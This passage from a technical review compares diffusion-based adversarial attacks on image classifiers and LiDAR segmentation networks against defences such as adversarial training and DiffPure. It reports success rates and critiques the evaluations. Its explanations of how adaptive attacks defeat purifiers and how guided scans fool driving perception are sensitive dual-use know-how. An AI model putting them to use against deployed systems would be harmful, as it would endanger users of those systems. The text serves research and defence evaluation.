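Dai and colleagues also tested AdvDiff against several defences. Adversarial training exposes the classifier to attacked images during training, and the other defences below alter the input or add randomness. The last column gives Huang and Tang's results for AdvDiff, from images made against Inception v3 instead of ResNet-50.

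| Defence | AutoAttack | AdvDiff, targeted | AdvDiff, untargeted | AdvDiff, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.2% | 92.4% | 94.5% | not given |
| DiffPure | 22.2% | 41.6% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 38.9% | 47.6% | 82.8% | 71.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | 20.6% | 17.4% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| Fewer colour levels | 19.8% | 15.8% | 52.6% | 44.4% |

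Every figure in the last column is closer to the untargeted version's figure than to the targeted version's, which supports the idea that Huang and Tang ran AdvDiff untargeted. But ScoreAdv, which uses AdvDiff's targeted shift, did about as well in their tests, with 52.4% against random resizing and 46.3% against fewer colour levels. A different generator or a stronger push could therefore have raised AdvDiff's rates even if they ran it targeted.

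Dai and colleagues explain AdvDiff's success by the source of its images. Defences assume that an attacker adds a perturbation to an image from the training data, they argue, while AdvDiff's images come from a generative model. Adversarial training shows what this assumption means in practice. It looks for classifier weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

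The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier to classify the image correctly despite it. This training doesn't cover larger changes, such as a redrawn outline. On MNIST, adversarial training of LeNet-5 reduced PGD's success rate from 99.8% to 25.6%, but AdvDiff's only from 94.2% to 88.6%.

The source of the images can't be the whole explanation. Classifiers usually handle test photographs well, even though those aren't in the training data either. If a new source were enough to defeat a defence, targeted AdvDiff should have beaten AutoAttack every time, but it did worse against random resizing and fewer colour levels, where its changes were apparently as fragile as ordinary perturbations. Untargeted AdvDiff, which makes larger changes, did much better against both defences. The size and type of change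 therefore seem to matter more than whether a generator made the image.

The table also lacks each defence's error rate on unattacked images. *DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, reports one for DiffPure. WideResNet-50-2 mislabelled 23% of unattacked ImageNet photographs after purification, even with a majority vote over eight purified copies. AutoAttack's 22.2% is no higher, so DiffPure probably removed its effect completely. Targeted AdvDiff's 41.6% suggests that some of its changes survived.

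### Purification against an informed attacker

The AdvDiff images in those tests were made using the gradient of an undefended classifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier can make an adaptive attack, which also passes the gradient back through the defence.

Kassis and colleagues found two faults in earlier adaptive tests of diffusion purifiers. First, many tests purified the final image only once. Purification adds new random noise each time, so a single result is weak evidence of robustness. If an image fools the classifier after 20% of purifications, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once.

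The second fault was in the gradients. Programs usually save memory through gradient checkpointing, and Kassis and colleagues found errors in how existing code implemented it. In one case, rounding could make the backward pass run the denoising network at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. The attacks then used slightly wrong gradients, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

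They corrected both faults and attacked DiffPure with 256 images from each dataset. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The strict rule in the table requires the classifier to be right on every purified copy of an image.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All 10 copies right | 89.1% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Majority of 10 copies | 91.0% | 39.5% |
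| ImageNet | All 8 copies right | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet | Majority of 8 copies | 77.0% | 29.7% |

A majority vote helps, but another kind of attack defeats it. Kassis and colleagues used learned smoothing filters to change neighbouring pixels together, limiting LPIPS to 0.05 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0% on ImageNet and about 3% on CIFAR-10. This fits the earlier Gaussian example, in which the denoiser erases faint patterns and keeps broad changes. Adding adversarial training didn't help, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%.

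They also offer a theorem that such attacks work by taking control of the denoising network. Its notation is misleading because it makes the network's weights depend on the input. The weights stay fixed, and the attack changes the picture that the network produces. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and they are consistent with the high success of Diff-PGD against a purifier.

DiffPure is thus useful mainly against attackers who don't know it is there. AdvDiff's success rates of 41.6% and 75.2% probably understate what an informed attacker could achieve, so a tester shouldn't report them as the defence's failure rate.

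### Training a classifier on AdvDiff images

Another possible defence is to generate AdvDiff images and train the classifier to label them correctly. Dai and colleagues tried this on MNIST with ResNet-18 and 1,000 images per digit. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers after three kinds of training.

| Training | Ordinary digits | PGD | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
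| With AdvDiff images | 99.2% | 16.8% | about 32% |
| With PGD images | 95.2% | 79.2% | 13.5% |

Training on AdvDiff images quadrupled accuracy under AdvDiff without reducing accuracy on ordinary digits, but the new classifier still misclassified about two thirds of the attacked images. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the unlimited supply of starting noise, which lets an attacker keep generating images unlike those in the training set.

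The training method may matter as much. Standard adversarial training attacks the current version of the classifier at every update. If the AdvDiff images were instead a fixed set made against the original classifier, the retrained classifier learned from old attacks and was then tested on new ones. Repeating the attack throughout training would be a fairer test but slow, because each MNIST image takes 500 denoising steps per run.

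Flipped labels are a further problem. In the user study, people marked about 10% of AdvDiff's digits as flipped. If the training set had the same share, about 1,000 of the 10,000 images used to train the classifier had wrong labels. A classifier that read a flipped test image correctly would also be marked wrong, so even a perfect one couldn't reach 100%.

### A black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores

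An attacker without access to the classifier's gradient can use its output scores instead of relying on transfer. Many services return a probability for each class, so the attacker can try small changes and keep those that lower the probability of the true label. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to diffusion by partly noising a photograph, then using the classifier's scores to adjust the picture as they denoise it. They also condition the diffusion model on a second class, the wrong class that the classifier currently rates highest, so that the diffusion model itself can move the picture toward the decision boundary.

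The tests used 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers. The table gives the average accuracy after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. APA is a transfer attack from Jiang and colleagues. The score-based rows show results for one of six score-based search methods.

| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA, strongest version | none | 17.7% | 72.0 |
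| Scores only | up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Scores and a moderate competing condition | up to 725 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| Scores and a strong competing condition | up to 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The queries cause most of the drop in accuracy. In a separate test with half as many queries, the competing condition alone left ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy and ViT-B at 88.8%. Query scores alone reduced these to 20.8% and 24.0%, and the two together reduced them to 14.2% and 17.3%.

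Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a strong competing condition can add features of the wrong class, and FID doesn't measure how often this changes the image's true label. They also developed a gentler variant that uses extra queries to search for a small change to the original class condition. At the smaller budget, it lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points, depending on the search method, and raised FID by at most 0.7. The gentler variant looks safer for a tester who wants to preserve true labels.

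The attack also worked on four adversarially trained classifiers, where a strong competing condition reduced average accuracy from 83.2% to 5.5%. These are older Inception-type networks trained mainly on single-step perturbations, so the result may not hold for classifiers trained with PGD.

NatADiff left ViT-B with 37.7% accuracy on images made using other classifiers, an error rate of about 62%. This is much closer to what Collins and colleagues found than to the 6.6% in Huang and Tang's table. Another attack in the comparison sees only the classifier's top label and moves along the decision boundary toward the original photograph. It became weaker with more queries, leaving ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. Many of its images were so close to the boundary that saving them as 8-bit files restored the correct label.

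### Adversarial guidance on LiDAR range images

Self-driving cars map the road with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A range image stores one scan as a grid of pixels, each giving the distance to the nearest surface in one direction. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, car or building. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* applies adversarial guidance to this task.

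The generator is a latent diffusion model that takes a map of the desired labels and produces a matching scan of 64 by 1,024 pixels in 50 DDIM steps. During the second half of these steps, the attack decodes the latent, computes a segmentation network's average loss over the labelled pixels, and shifts the latent along the gradient to raise this loss. Like DPAC, it divides the gradient by its length. Each attacked scan is paired with an unguided scan generated from the same starting noise and map, so comparing the two shows the effect of guidance.

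The researchers generated 1,024 scans per setting from SemanticKITTI, a standard driving dataset. They used the gradient of one network, CENet, and measured transfer on another, RangeNet++. The table gives the relative loss in average intersection over union (IoU), the usual score. For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the map assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. FRID is a version of FID for range images, and SegPGD is a bounded attack designed for segmentation.

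| Attack | Strength or limit | Loss on CENet | Loss on RangeNet++ | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | 106.9 |
| Guided | 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guided | 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guided | 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD | 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD | 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |
| SegPGD | 0.120 | 98.0% | 69.9% | 133.4 |

SegPGD with a limit of 0.016 does more damage to both networks than guidance at any tested strength, and its FRID is lower than that of guidance at strength 6. On these measures, an attacker would have little reason to choose guidance. The researchers conclude that guided scans can transfer better at similar realism, which is true for the two settings they compare, guidance at strength 6 and SegPGD at its smallest limit.

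The percentage losses are also relative to very low scores. On unguided scans, average IoU was only 9.19 out of 100 for CENet and 18.91 for RangeNet++, so CENet's 46.8% loss is a fall from 9.2 to 4.9. Both networks were trained on real scans and did worse on generated ones. Results for common classes are more informative. At strength 6, CENet's IoU for cars fell from 42.1 to 5.8, and RangeNet++'s from 68.5 to 31.3.

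The most useful result for other guided attacks is that starting guidance earlier improved transfer to other networks. At strength 6, starting a quarter of the way through the run instead of halfway raised the loss on CENet by 7 points and the loss on RangeNet++ by 11. At strength 10, waiting until three quarters of the way through reduced the losses by 14 and 22 points. The earlier steps mattered more for transfer than for success on the guiding network. This fits the idea that early shifts change broad features, which different networks share, while late ones add patterns that mainly affect the network that supplied the gradient. Starting earlier also made the scans less realistic, with FRID rising from 108.6 to 123.2.

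Guidance can change the true labels of individual pixels in a scan, but the tests still treat the original map as the truth. At every guidance strength, the largest pixel change was close to 2, apparently on a scale from −1 to 1. A slight shift in a car's outline could cause this, because pixels at its edge would then measure the distance to the wall behind it. Removing the car could also cause it, and a network that then found no car would be right. Telling these cases apart would require comparing a sample of the attacked scans with their maps and with the matching scans generated without guidance.
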